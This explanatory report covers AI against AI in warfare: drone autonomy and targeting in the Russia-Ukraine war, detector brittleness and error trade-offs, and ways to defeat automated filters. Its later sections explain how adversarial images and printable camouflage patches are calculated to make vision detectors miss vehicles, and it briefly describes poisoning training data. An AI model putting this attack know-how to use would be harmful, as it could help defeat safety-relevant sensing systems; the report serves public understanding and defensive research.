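# Military AI Against Military AI: Autonomous Drones, Deceptive Data and the Competition Between States

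## What does it mean for militaries to set AI against AI?

Armed forces use machine-learning software to find and identify targets, sort surveillance images, recognise radio signals and block malicious files. Their opponents design vehicles, signals, files and messages that the same software will misread. Military AI against military AI is the contest between these two efforts. Only one side needs a computer. Its opponent may use AI to calculate a misleading pattern, or may simply use paint. In June 2026, Russian military trucks with vivid stripes appeared on roads in occupied Ukraine. Experts in *Zebra Trucks*, a report by the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), explained the stripes as an attempt to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones.

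### Classifiers, detectors and their training

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. Given a photograph, it returns a label, such as "truck", and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the photograph fits that label. An object detector also marks where each object is in the picture, normally with a rectangle. Drones mostly need detectors, since a target's position matters as much as its type. Small onboard computers often use the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which process a whole image in a single pass.

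Image-recognition software learns what a truck looks like from examples rather than from a programmer's description. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. The model contains millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, the software computes an answer, measures how far it is from the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained models to spot small drones with thermal cameras. The models had between 3 million and 44 million adjustable numbers, and the largest training set held about 124,000 frames, which the training program went through 300 times.

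During training, a detector learns to associate a label with whatever appears alongside it in those images, relevant or not. Many of the thermal recordings had timestamps or temperature scales printed over the picture, and one detector sometimes reported a drone where there was only a stray character from the camera's display.

A detector also becomes unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, which researchers call out of distribution. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program as "confidently wrong". Its training data covered a single surface-to-air missile at an oblique angle, but the test required it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while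 its confidence was 90 per cent.

Engineers call such software brittle. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the researcher and former navy aviator Missy Cummings traces brittleness to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. A driverless-car company can film more, but an army often can't collect the missing views, because it may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little else.

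In the thermal-camera experiments, one detector missed 54 per cent of the drones in fresh footage from its own data set. It missed 99.9 per cent in footage from a different set, which was filmed from a flying drone and stored in false colour. Lenhard and colleagues could not separate the effect of the colours from that of the new viewpoint and scenery, but they did find that data mattered more than design. On one test, a combined accuracy score ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 out of 1 when they changed the training data but kept the same model, and only from 0.65 to 0.76 when they changed the model but kept the same data.

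Nobody was trying to deceive any of these systems, but an enemy can cause the same failure on purpose. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint on the striped trucks does this by pushing them out of distribution.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A detector generates many candidate objects, and someone has to set a confidence threshold, the score a candidate must exceed for the software to report it. The software can then miss a target, which means it fails to report a real one, or raise a false alarm, which means it reports a target where there is none. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for a NATO air-power centre, illustrates these errors with software that might mistake an enemy fighter jet for a bird, or a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

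Lenhard and colleagues define the two error rates as fractions:

- miss rate = missed targets ÷ (missed targets + detected targets)
- false-alarm share = false detections ÷ (false detections + correct detections)

Suppose a thousand drones pass the camera. At the rates in the study, one of the smaller detectors would find 581 and raise about 337 false alarms. A larger one would find only 463, but with about 14 false alarms. The better choice depends on the use. Guards at an airfield might accept hundreds of false alarms to catch another hundred drones. But the smaller detector would be disastrous in a weapon that attacks whatever it detects, because more than a third of its detections are wrong.

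Adjusting the detection threshold of a single model involves the same trade-off. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied civilian drones that search for missing people. At a stricter threshold, their standard detector found 45.1 per cent of the people in mountain photographs, with 0.87 false alarms per image. A looser threshold raised the share of people found to 53.1 per cent but nearly doubled false alarms, to 1.68 per image.

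A detection threshold set in one place can also produce too many false alarms in another. Venkat and Anjali set their thresholds at one location, aiming for a fixed number of false alarms, and then used them unchanged at others. False alarms there were 1.7 times the target in one run and more than 3 times the target in another. An army that tunes a detector on its own training ground should expect a similar problem when the fighting moves elsewhere, even before the enemy tries to deceive the detector.

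### How much the weapon decides

The consequences of an error depend on how much of the attack a person still controls. Under remote control, a person flies the drone over a video link, finds the target on a screen and steers until impact. Software may draw boxes around likely vehicles, but the pilot can ignore them. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and onboard software controls the last part of the flight. The US-made Hornet drones that Ukraine uses reportedly have such a mode. In autonomous target search, people set an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds and selects what to attack.

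Human supervision is separate from this scale. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each attack, while one with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person who is watching stops it. Warships have used the second arrangement since the 1970s in radar-guided guns that pick out and shoot at incoming missiles, because a crew has no time to approve every burst. Supervision from a distance is less reliable, since the person on the loop cannot stop a drone if jamming cuts the link to it.

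Lawyers and diplomats have struggled to turn this scale into a definition. As late as July 2026, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Most attempts do use the same verbs. Sari (2026), a working paper from the University of Exeter, quotes one definition of weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, and a United Nations draft that adds "identify". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls selection "the definitional core". Selection separates autonomous weapons from decision-support tools, which inform a human choice, and from weapons that only deliver force against a target a person chose in advance.

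On 4 September 2026, six weeks after Tan's complaint, a UN group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, its chair told the UN preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The report's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon is a system that can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by the person operating it. Before the adoption, the chair had explained what counts as selecting a target, according to an automatic UN transcript. If the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves, they have determined the targets. If they name only a class of objects and the system works out which of them to attack, the system is selecting. The chair added that the test is what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone with a working search mode would seem to qualify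 even if its crews usually fly it by hand.

The effect of deception depends on how autonomous the drone is. Stripes do little against a pilot who watches the video because, as Humphreys points out, a human easily sees through the disguise. Under terminal guidance, they might still make the software lose track of a truck that a person has correctly chosen. In autonomous target search, no person looks at the truck, so the weapon acts on the classifier's mistake.

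### Automated filters and four ways to defeat them

Target recognition is one kind of automated filter, a system that sorts images, signals, files or messages and determines what people see, act on or block. Imagery triage, which picks out the few pictures worth an analyst's time, is another, as are signal classification, malware detection and the content moderation that removes social media posts. These systems typically score their inputs and apply a threshold, so they make the same two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and an opponent can attack them in similar ways.

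*Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes a signal filter that looks for drones in data from mobile-phone base stations, where real drones appear among many false objects. Each object receives one confidence score based on its position and another based on its velocity, and the filter discards it only if both fall below their thresholds. The designers set each threshold so that 95 per cent of known drones scored above it, so the filter should lose at most one known drone in twenty. It cut the average number of false objects per frame from 61.34 to 2.58. An opponent would want all its drones to resemble the ones that the filter wrongly discards.

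Venkat and Anjali tested a form of triage in which the drone saves radio capacity by sending only its 16 highest-scoring image crops to the ground. With the standard detector, those crops included the missing person in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for everything the detector had marked. In the other 29 per cent, a human reviewing the crops could not correct the omission, because no crop would show the person.

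There are four broad ways to defeat such a filter.

**Hiding** removes the evidence, as a hiker in drab clothes does by accident. In Venkat and Anjali's own footage, the best detector ranked a motionless person in earth tones, seen from 60 metres or higher, among its top 16 candidates in at most 7.5 per cent of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, the figure reached 100 per cent in some clips from 90 metres, though the samples were small and the vest helped little from 117 metres.

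**Decoys** supply false evidence. A bird that mistakes a scarecrow for a farmer has seen the shape correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. Decoys produce false alarms, whereas hiding produces missed targets. In war, responding to a false alarm can use up a missile.

**Deceptive inputs** leave the real object in plain view but cause the program to misclassify it. Alhajjar gives the example of spam: a sender who knows which words and word counts a filter looks for can write the message using acceptable ones, so it reaches the inbox with its purpose intact. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input designed, usually by calculation, to make a model err. Striped paint is cruder, since it may work simply by being unfamiliar to the model.

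**Poisoned training data** corrupts a spam filter before it goes into use. A spammer might open thousands of mailboxes and mark his own messages as "not spam". A filter trained on users' reports will then let his messages through, even if he doesn't disguise them.

The differences matter because a remedy for one problem may be useless against another. A sharper camera may help to find the hiker in drab clothes, but it does not fix a poisoned training set.

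### Two meanings of "arms race"

People call this contest an arms race in two senses. One is a build-up, in which states acquire more or better weapons because their rivals do. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, gave this reasoning in 2016, when he said that his department would not delegate lethal authority to a machine but might have to reconsider because authoritarian regimes might do so. Rising budgets establish a race of this kind only if there is also some sign that one state is buying weapons in response to another.

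The other meaning is a cycle of measure and countermeasure between particular devices and tricks, which can continue without either army ending up with more weapons. Humphreys told RFE/RL that once dazzle paint fools a drone's classifier, the developers have to retrain it on thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again".

A build-up can also happen without such a cycle. Two states at peace may accumulate autonomous weapons for years without learning how well each could fool the other's. The build-up and the cycle can also reinforce each other, for instance if an army whose drones keep attacking decoys buys more drones. But repainting a truck in Ukraine to fool drones is not evidence that the United States and China are in a build-up.

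How much do military drones now decide without human input? How reliably can an opponent fool drones and automated filters outside the laboratory, and what does it cost to defend these systems? Are the major powers building up their arsenals in response to one another, and does the contest make war more likely or harder to stop? If so, can law or agreement limit the contest?

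## How much do military drones now decide for themselves?

Most drones in the Russia-Ukraine war still attack targets that a person has chosen. Thousands now steer themselves through the final approach, and a much smaller number seem to pick their own targets. The evidence for self-steering is stronger, because reporters have watched in person as software took over for a drone's last few hundred metres. The evidence for autonomous target search comes mostly from wreckage and from accounts by manufacturers or one of the warring sides.

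### How jamming led to autonomy

In the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in February 2022, the most common drones were commercial quadcopters, small four-rotor aircraft that a pilot flies by radio. They used a standard frequency, so a transmitter could cut the pilot off by emitting enough noise on it. Within months, operators of the Mavic, a popular Chinese model, had new firmware that let them change frequencies, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*. Jammers then adapted too. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov says that a unit may find all the frequencies it uses today jammed a month later.

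One way to counter jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind it and carries video to the pilot and commands back. A jammer has no radio link to attack, and the pilot keeps full control until impact. The other way is terminal guidance by machine vision, in which software stores an image of the chosen target and can follow it even if the target moves and the link fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Ukraine's interest in machine vision to drones that lost their signal before they reached the target.

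The Russian and Ukrainian armies both adopted machine vision in about mid-2023, but for a while drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable worked better. Russia's Lancet-3, a loitering munition, could lock onto targets automatically by late 2023. Footage published in January 2024 showed one that had locked onto an armoured vehicle swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. That summer the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. Fibre-optic drones did not need such algorithms, and Russian forces used these drones to hit armoured equipment from mid-2024. A year later Ukraine was still trying to match Russia's production of them. But the length of cable a drone can carry limits its range, so fibre-optic drones cannot strike targets 200 kilometres behind the front.

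Russia has also made the radio link harder to jam, an approach that keeps a person involved. Some of its long-range drones now carry cameras and form mesh networks, in which each aircraft can relay signals for the others. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes how Russia uses these drones for precision strikes on Kyiv.

Jamming also disrupts the satellite signals that long-range drones use to navigate. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Russia had equipped its Geran drones, which are the same type as Iran's Shahed, to find their position without satellites by using stored images of the terrain. Such a drone is autonomous only in its navigation, and a person may still have entered its destination before launch. Press reports often use the word "autonomous" for both this kind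 of navigation and target search.

Jamming is only part of the reason for giving drones more autonomy. The Azov officer put electronic warfare at only about 10 per cent of the effort to stop drones. Nets, observation posts, shotguns and interceptor drones make up much of the rest, and a net can still catch a drone that flies without a radio link. His unit also values the software because it helps with orientation and identifying targets, and lets a crew launch several drones at once. That matters to armies that are short of people, and Meduza lists drone units' need for trained personnel among the weapon's main drawbacks.

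### One strike, phase by phase

The officer's account of attacks on Russian supply roads covers the early phases of an AI-assisted strike, which begins with human decisions. Commanders assign each unit a section of road, and intelligence staff tell the crews which vehicles and cargoes to look for first. The drone then flies to its section. As long as it has a link (Azov uses the satellite service Starlink, among others), the crew can send it elsewhere or call off the attack.

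Over the road, the drone enters what the officer called "hunting mode". Its camera scans the traffic while the software looks for vehicles and classifies them by type. An operator watching the video can overrule the software at this stage, for instance if it has labelled a bus as an army truck.

The officer said that the software can also recognise a type of target and attack it automatically, and that the whole process can run without an operator "if necessary". He did not explain when that would be necessary. Azov's policy is that only the operator decides whether to attack, because the unit does not want to rely too heavily on AI.

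A drone's lock on a target and its final approach are easier to observe. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Joanna Kakissis watched the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law test its Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small first-person-view (FPV) drone that a pilot flies by looking through its camera. An employee drove a car along a dirt road. The pilot steered the drone towards the car and selected it, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the onboard computer flew the drone to the car, correcting its course all the way.

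Dozens of Ukrainian units already use this model, and its software takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. An operator who notices a mistake after the software locks onto a target has at most that long to act, and only if the link to the drone still works.

### From trials to ten thousand Hornets

The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither army had yet used AI drones at scale. Its analysts did not count machine vision as full AI, because a drone that locks onto a target still needs a person to find it. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said that drones had trouble homing in on moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise anything from 500 metres away. The demonstration for NPR looks like progress by comparison, although a lone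 car on an open road, with no jammer or nets, is a very easy target.

The same manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally did work on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, and its use spread on those drones. The Hornet is a fixed-wing loitering munition from Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The basic version can fly 50 kilometres. Azov's crews modified it themselves, tested the modified version in early winter and began using it in combat in January or February 2026. By June the modified drones could reach 250 kilometres.

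The extra range put more valuable and less defended targets within reach. Supplies travel in backpacks and cars close to the front, in trucks further back, and in long trailers and trains beyond that. The officer estimated that destroying a car near the front deprives Russia of about 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker in the rear holds several tonnes. Russia must also protect a larger area as the distance grows. Russian troops responded by hanging nets over roads deep in the rear, posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical stretches and painting trucks in strange patterns. The officer said that none of this was effective yet and that his side already had a way to counter the measures it expected next.

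He spoke of severe fuel shortages in Crimea but did not say how many vehicles were destroyed, so the campaign's results are harder to judge than its methods. He called the drones "quite cheap" and said the modifications had not raised their cost, but he gave no figure. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion in 2026 to buy 9 million drones. The average of about €3,300 each is a rough guide to prices, since it covers everything from small quadcopters to long-range aircraft.

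The campaign's size is clearer. On 2 September a defence source confirmed to the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. Rozouvan (2026) also reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source described targets inside Russia, whereas the roads in Azov's account run largely through occupied Ukraine, so the two accounts may only partly overlap.

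The judgement of June 2025 no longer holds, at least for terminal guidance. It is unclear how many Hornets also searched for targets themselves, because "AI guidance and targeting" could describe either a drone that found a truck unaided or one that followed a truck an operator had chosen. A Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass said that most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously, but the source was referring to pre-programmed routes. Operators still controlled some of the drones sent against valuable targets.

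Even 10,000 Hornets are a small part of the drone war. Russia used about that many one-way attack drones of all kinds on one day in October, and 8,836 on another at the start of December, according to *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026).

The best period for light drones may also be over. In September, *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) still rated mid-range strike drones as effective on some of the most intense sectors. In a December issue of her *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026), Kryzhanivska cited a Ukrainian officer who thought that mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms could no longer disrupt supplies. FPV drones and mid-range drones with warheads of at least 20 kilograms had taken over most of that work. The weapon's size has changed, but heavier drones can use the same kinds of guidance.

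### The ten-drone test of 2024

Azov's operators make the final decision as a matter of policy. But Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has said that on at least one occasion drones were sent to attack without anyone making that decision. In mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in a setting nicknamed "Terminator mode", to search for targets and attack whatever they found. The story became public on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an interview with Kokhanovskyy.

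The evidence for this claim is thin. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no connection to their crew and sent back no video, so nobody watched them choose or hit anything. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that they concluded from these flights that the ten had destroyed "a couple of soldiers, one truck". But artillery or other drones could have hit soldiers and trucks near a heavily contested town. The later flights also could not show what the ten had passed over or missed.

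Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, so he is not a neutral witness. *Line Crossed?* (2026), a short item in Small Wars Journal, treated his remarks as confirmation. Two months later, Gerald Mako was more careful in the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), noting that the claim comes from one industry figure and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Mako's reading fits the evidence better. The test probably took place, since Kokhanovskyy would gain little by inventing a breach of his own government's rules, but its results are uncertain.

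Even if everything happened as Kokhanovskyy said, the software did something fairly crude. He said of the mode, "Everything it sees will be killed." On that description, the drones had to detect people and vehicles but did not have to tell Russians from Ukrainians, or soldiers from civilians. Whoever chose the area had made those distinctions for them by assuming that only Russian troops would be there. The test was a one-off, and one academic told *New Scientist* that it must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective.

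### Russian drones that search

Russia has used autonomous search since at least the spring of 2025, when Ukrainian intelligence reported that a drone called the V2U was searching for and selecting its own targets in the Sumy region, according to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian swarm drone, possibly the same model, that detected, classified and selected targets and could strike without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six, with coloured wings so that the drones could recognise one another. The institute acknowledged that such weapons existed but regarded these flights as tests, and so wrote that the revolution had not arrived.

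The best-documented attack came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported that AI had guided the drone without human control. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and others like it and found cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer held unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

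This is much stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's story. A drone that neither sends nor receives signals has no pilot, and it would not need a list of target types if it only followed a stored route. However, the investigators all came from one side of the war. The reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, which had failed to explode, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed. The presence of code for recognising targets also does not prove that the code determined where the drone struck that day.

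The investigators believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software chose the exact target, such as a propane tank, once it was close. This counts as selection under the test that the chair of the UN expert group set out, because the system works out which object of a given class to attack. But people had already decided to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. The Insider reported that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Ukraine has also been testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

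Kryzhanivska reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator. The next day the *Financial Times* described automatic target detection as a way around Ukrainian jamming. In a Ukrainian-language summary, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, Skuratov (2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, as explaining that the standard program keeps a jammed drone looking for a target for as long as it has fuel, while another program makes it strike wherever it is.

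Defenders normally jam a drone hoping it will get lost and do less harm. Over a city, either program could instead lead a jammed drone to hit another building. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov also warned that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them, and that all the missiles that work against them are imported. On 3 December, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. Skuratov does not report how the drone came to hit the roof, so it would be premature to attribute these deaths to autonomous search.

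The analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. Over 48 hours, it sent some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight, although these drones are more efficient at night. Luzghin thinks the daylight flights served to calibrate their optical guidance, but he also mentions psychological coercion. Another possible explanation comes from the military analyst Rob Lee, who sees a growing willingness in Moscow to take risks in Kyiv's diplomatic quarter.

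### Drones that hunt drones

Defending against drones also pushes militaries toward autonomy, because the targets are fast. Ukraine has used AI-enabled interceptor drones since at least mid-2025, and Schmidt's company is the main producer. Sensors on the ground find the incoming drone, and the interceptor homes in on it using machine vision or signals from a ground station. Meduza estimates that each interceptor is less likely to succeed than many anti-aircraft missiles but is cheap enough to make up for it.

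Russia's equivalent, the Yolka, carries no warhead and destroys small drones by ramming them. It reportedly works less well when its crew launches it towards the sun. It may damage larger drones without destroying them, and they can then fall on houses.

An interceptor usually chases its target and hits it from behind, so it must be faster than the target. This is difficult against jet-powered drones. On 8 December Ukraine's defence ministry announced that an AI-guided interceptor had for the first time shot down a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on. According to Laichter (2026), in *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*, the software has to detect and track the target, predict where the two aircraft will meet and correct the interceptor's course in the last seconds.

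A human pilot cannot do this because there is too little time to react. Suppose an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour meets a target flying at 400. The interceptor is too slow to catch the target from behind, but if it approaches head-on, the gap closes at 700 kilometres an hour, or 194 metres a second. If its camera first picks out the target at 500 metres, about 2.6 seconds remain.

The announcement did not give the date, place, unit or interceptor model, and the manufacturer supplied the published footage. A single interception is also not enough to establish a success rate. It does suggest where autonomy will go next, since seven Ukrainian manufacturers are developing final-approach guidance for targets flying faster than 400 kilometres an hour. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that requires a person only at the last step.

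Removing that person would raise fewer objections here than in an attack on a road, because the target has no one on board. But Ukraine also sends up helicopters and light aircraft to hunt drones, and a false alarm could kill one of their crews.

Many interceptions still depend on a communications link. In November new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, caused communication problems for Ukrainian helicopter crews and for the jet interceptors that hunt fast drones. Kryzhanivska reports that after three days, every mission that used the service had failed.

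### Does every drone still need an operator?

In July 2026 Meduza wrote that every drone so far needed at least one human operator, and would until AI could find targets and decide to kill. A month later it published its summary of the Zaporizhzhia findings. The two articles describe different weapons, so they conflict less than they seem to. The July article was about cheap, mass-produced drones, whose cameras are usually too crude and whose flights are too short for them to hunt for targets on their own. The claim still holds for most drones in the war, but it was too strong as a statement about every drone, given what Ukrainian intelligence had reported about the V2U a year earlier.

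| System | Who picks the individual target | Who steers at the end | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | Pilot | Pilot | Widespread use by both armies |
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | Pilot | Software | Manufacturer's demonstration, seen by NPR |
| Hornet, as Azov flies it | Operator, with help from software | Software | Azov officer |
| Geran on a stored route | Planner, before launch | Autopilot | Meduza |
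| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Software, near a place that a person chose | Software | Ukrainian investigators |
| Quadcopters, Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Software | Software | One drone maker |

Meduza's complaint about operators concerned staffing, and even the Molniya needs someone to program and launch it. Autonomy changes how many drones one person can handle. A pilot who has to steer an FPV drone until impact can attack one target at a time, while a crew whose drones find and follow vehicles by themselves can launch several, as Azov's officer said his unit does. But if the operator must still approve every strike, the drones may find targets faster than one person can check them. Armies short of trained people will then have a reason to drop that requirement even where nobody is jamming the link.

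## How can an image be made so that a machine misreads it?

An adversarial example is an image with many slight changes that all push a classifier's answer in the same direction, so their combined effect can make it misread the image.

### Many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier decides whether a black-and-white photograph shows a truck. The photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness x by a weight w, a number that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

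s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

If the score s is above zero, the answer is "truck". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and an image of a truck scores 1.5. An opponent who knows the weights can darken each pixel that has a positive weight and brighten each pixel that has a negative one. Changing one pixel by 0.02 lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 such changes lower it by 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports a truck. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for most people to notice.

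Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes lighter or darker, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the calculated shift. This is why a classifier can correctly classify images from a noisy camera and still misread one altered by a much fainter calculated pattern.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m and each pixel changes by ε, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays the same. They tested this on a classifier of the same simple type, which told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6 per cent of the normal digits and 99 per cent of the altered ones. The changes were larger than in the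 truck example, but people could still read the digits.

### Following the gradient

A drone's detector has millions of weights in many layers, so nobody can read the harmful direction off them. But the method that trains the network can also find that direction. The training program measures the network's error with a number called the loss. To decide how to adjust the weights, it computes the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation works for pixels. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

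choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), where no pixel changes by more than ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the change to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues solved this approximately in one step:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

As in the truck example, the attacker changes each pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. One gradient calculation gives the direction for every pixel, so the attacker doesn't have to test 10,000 pixels one by one. Later methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and trim any change that exceeds the allowance. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "bus", reduces the loss for "bus" instead.

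A stricter confidence threshold may not filter out errors caused by altered images. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 87 per cent of altered photographs and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent.

### From faint noise to a printed patch

The research began with changes that people could hardly see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a label of their choice, and found such a change for every image they tried. One network labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier recognised none of the digits with calculated changes, but it recognised half of those with random noise about 16 times as strong, even though the noise left them hardly readable.

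Goodfellow and colleagues found that almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction produced a misleading image, so these images filled broad regions. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the images occupied tiny pockets scattered among the normal ones, in which case a small shift of the camera would probably have undone the effect. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a single faint pattern that caused errors on most natural photographs and carried over to other networks.

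In 2017 two groups moved from altering image files to making physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a calculated surface pattern, and a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a bright sticker without trying to disguise it. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the sticker was next to the banana.

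Brown and colleagues had not designed the sticker for that photograph or that table. They thought it worked because an image classifier must give a single label to a picture of several things, and so learns to pick out the most prominent one. The sticker was more prominent to the network than any real object. As a control, they tried a picture of an actual toaster, which was much less effective.

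"Adversarial Patch" predicts that if its toaster sticker is placed beside a banana, a detector, which labels each object separately, will report a toaster and still label everything else correctly. A toaster sticker would therefore be little use for hiding a truck from a drone. To hide the truck, a pattern has to lower the detector's score for the truck itself.

### What a physical pattern has to allow for

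Someone who alters an image file controls every pixel, but the appearance of a pattern printed on a truck's roof also depends on the printer, the changing light and the camera's unknown angle and distance. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues therefore simulated many views and searched for the pattern that worked best on average across them, a method they called expectation over transformation.

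A pattern has to be stronger to fool a machine from more viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues found that an image needed a larger change to keep fooling a machine when the image was rotated, shifted and rescaled than when it was only rotated, by up to 30 degrees. Solid objects generally needed larger changes than flat images. A pattern that has to fool a drone from any direction will therefore probably be easy for people to see.

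Printing brings further limits. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, calculated patterns to hide cars from an overhead camera. They penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would tend to blur together. The general objective for a physical pattern that hides an object looks like this:

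choose p to minimise E[S(A(p, x, t))] + α·N(p) + β·V(p)

The pattern is p, x is a scene, and t is a set of viewing conditions such as angle and light. A(p, x, t) is the picture the camera would take with the pattern in place, and S is the highest score the detector gives to any object in that picture. E is the average over many scenes and conditions. N(p) grows with unprintable colours and V(p) with abrupt changes in the pattern, while α and β set their weights. The aim is a printable pattern that leaves the detector, on average, least confident that a vehicle is there.

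The usefulness of the average depends on how accurate the simulation is, and adding more conditions does not always help. Woo and Lee included simulated rain, fog and snow when calculating some patterns and left them out of others. In ordinary test images, the roof pattern calculated without weather reduced the detector's scores by 73 per cent, and the one calculated with weather reduced them by 54 per cent. They concluded that simulated weather was unnecessary. But they also measured the detector's overall accuracy, which fell from 56.2 per cent to 4.1 per cent with the pattern calculated with weather and to 6.0 per cent with the other. The evidence against simulating weather is therefore weaker than they suggest.

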